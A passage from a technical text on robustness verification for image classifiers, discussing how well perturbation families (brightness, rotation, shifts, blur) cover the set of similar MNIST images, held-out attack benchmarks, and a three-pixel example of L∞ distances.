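Families with few parameters also give very thin sets. Brightness and rotation together produce a two-dimensional surface in the 784-dimensional space of MNIST images, and any finite number of such surfaces has zero volume. The set of similar images has positive volume because a digit looks the same after sufficiently faint noise in any direction. Thickening each family with a small L∞ ball, as suggested earlier for rounding errors, would give it volume, but the verifier would lose much of the advantage of few parameters.

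### Testing on families left out

One can check whether a collection of perturbation families approximates the set of similar images by training a classifier to handle some of the families and testing it on the others. If the collection covers most of that set, the classifier should do nearly as well on the families left out of training as on those included.

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) designed a benchmark for this kind of test in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. Its expanded version has eighteen new attacks with no pixel-norm limit, which developers are not supposed to train against. They found that robustness to the usual norm-bounded attacks is a poor guide to robustness on this benchmark, and that other training strategies can do better on it than standard training.

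Borji cites evidence that networks trained to handle one kind of noise fail on other kinds, including some that resemble the noise they trained on. Results from Laidlaw and colleagues on five unseen attacks suggest that training with a feature distance generalizes better, though still far from perfectly.

These tests measure the classifier, which may fail on a new family even if the perturbation set is good. A more direct test of the set is to measure the distance from an image in a held-out family to the nearest image in the set. A MILP solver can compute this distance exactly if the set is a finite union of polytopes and the distance is L∞.

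The three-pixel image (0, 1, 0) shows a white line on black. A perturbation set for it might include copies in which the line dims by up to half and copies in which it shifts left or right by up to one pixel, but leave out blur. The strongest blur produces the uniform grey image (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Every image in the set has a black pixel on at least one side, so the grey image is at least 1/3 away from all of them in L∞ distance. This is about ten times the standard radius of 8/255, so expanding the set with noise of that size would not reach the grey image.

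The convex hull of the shifted copies contains the grey image but, as in the earlier blur example, it also contains a double image with a black gap where the line was. Adding blur as a separate family would avoid this, but the designer would have to think of blur in advance.
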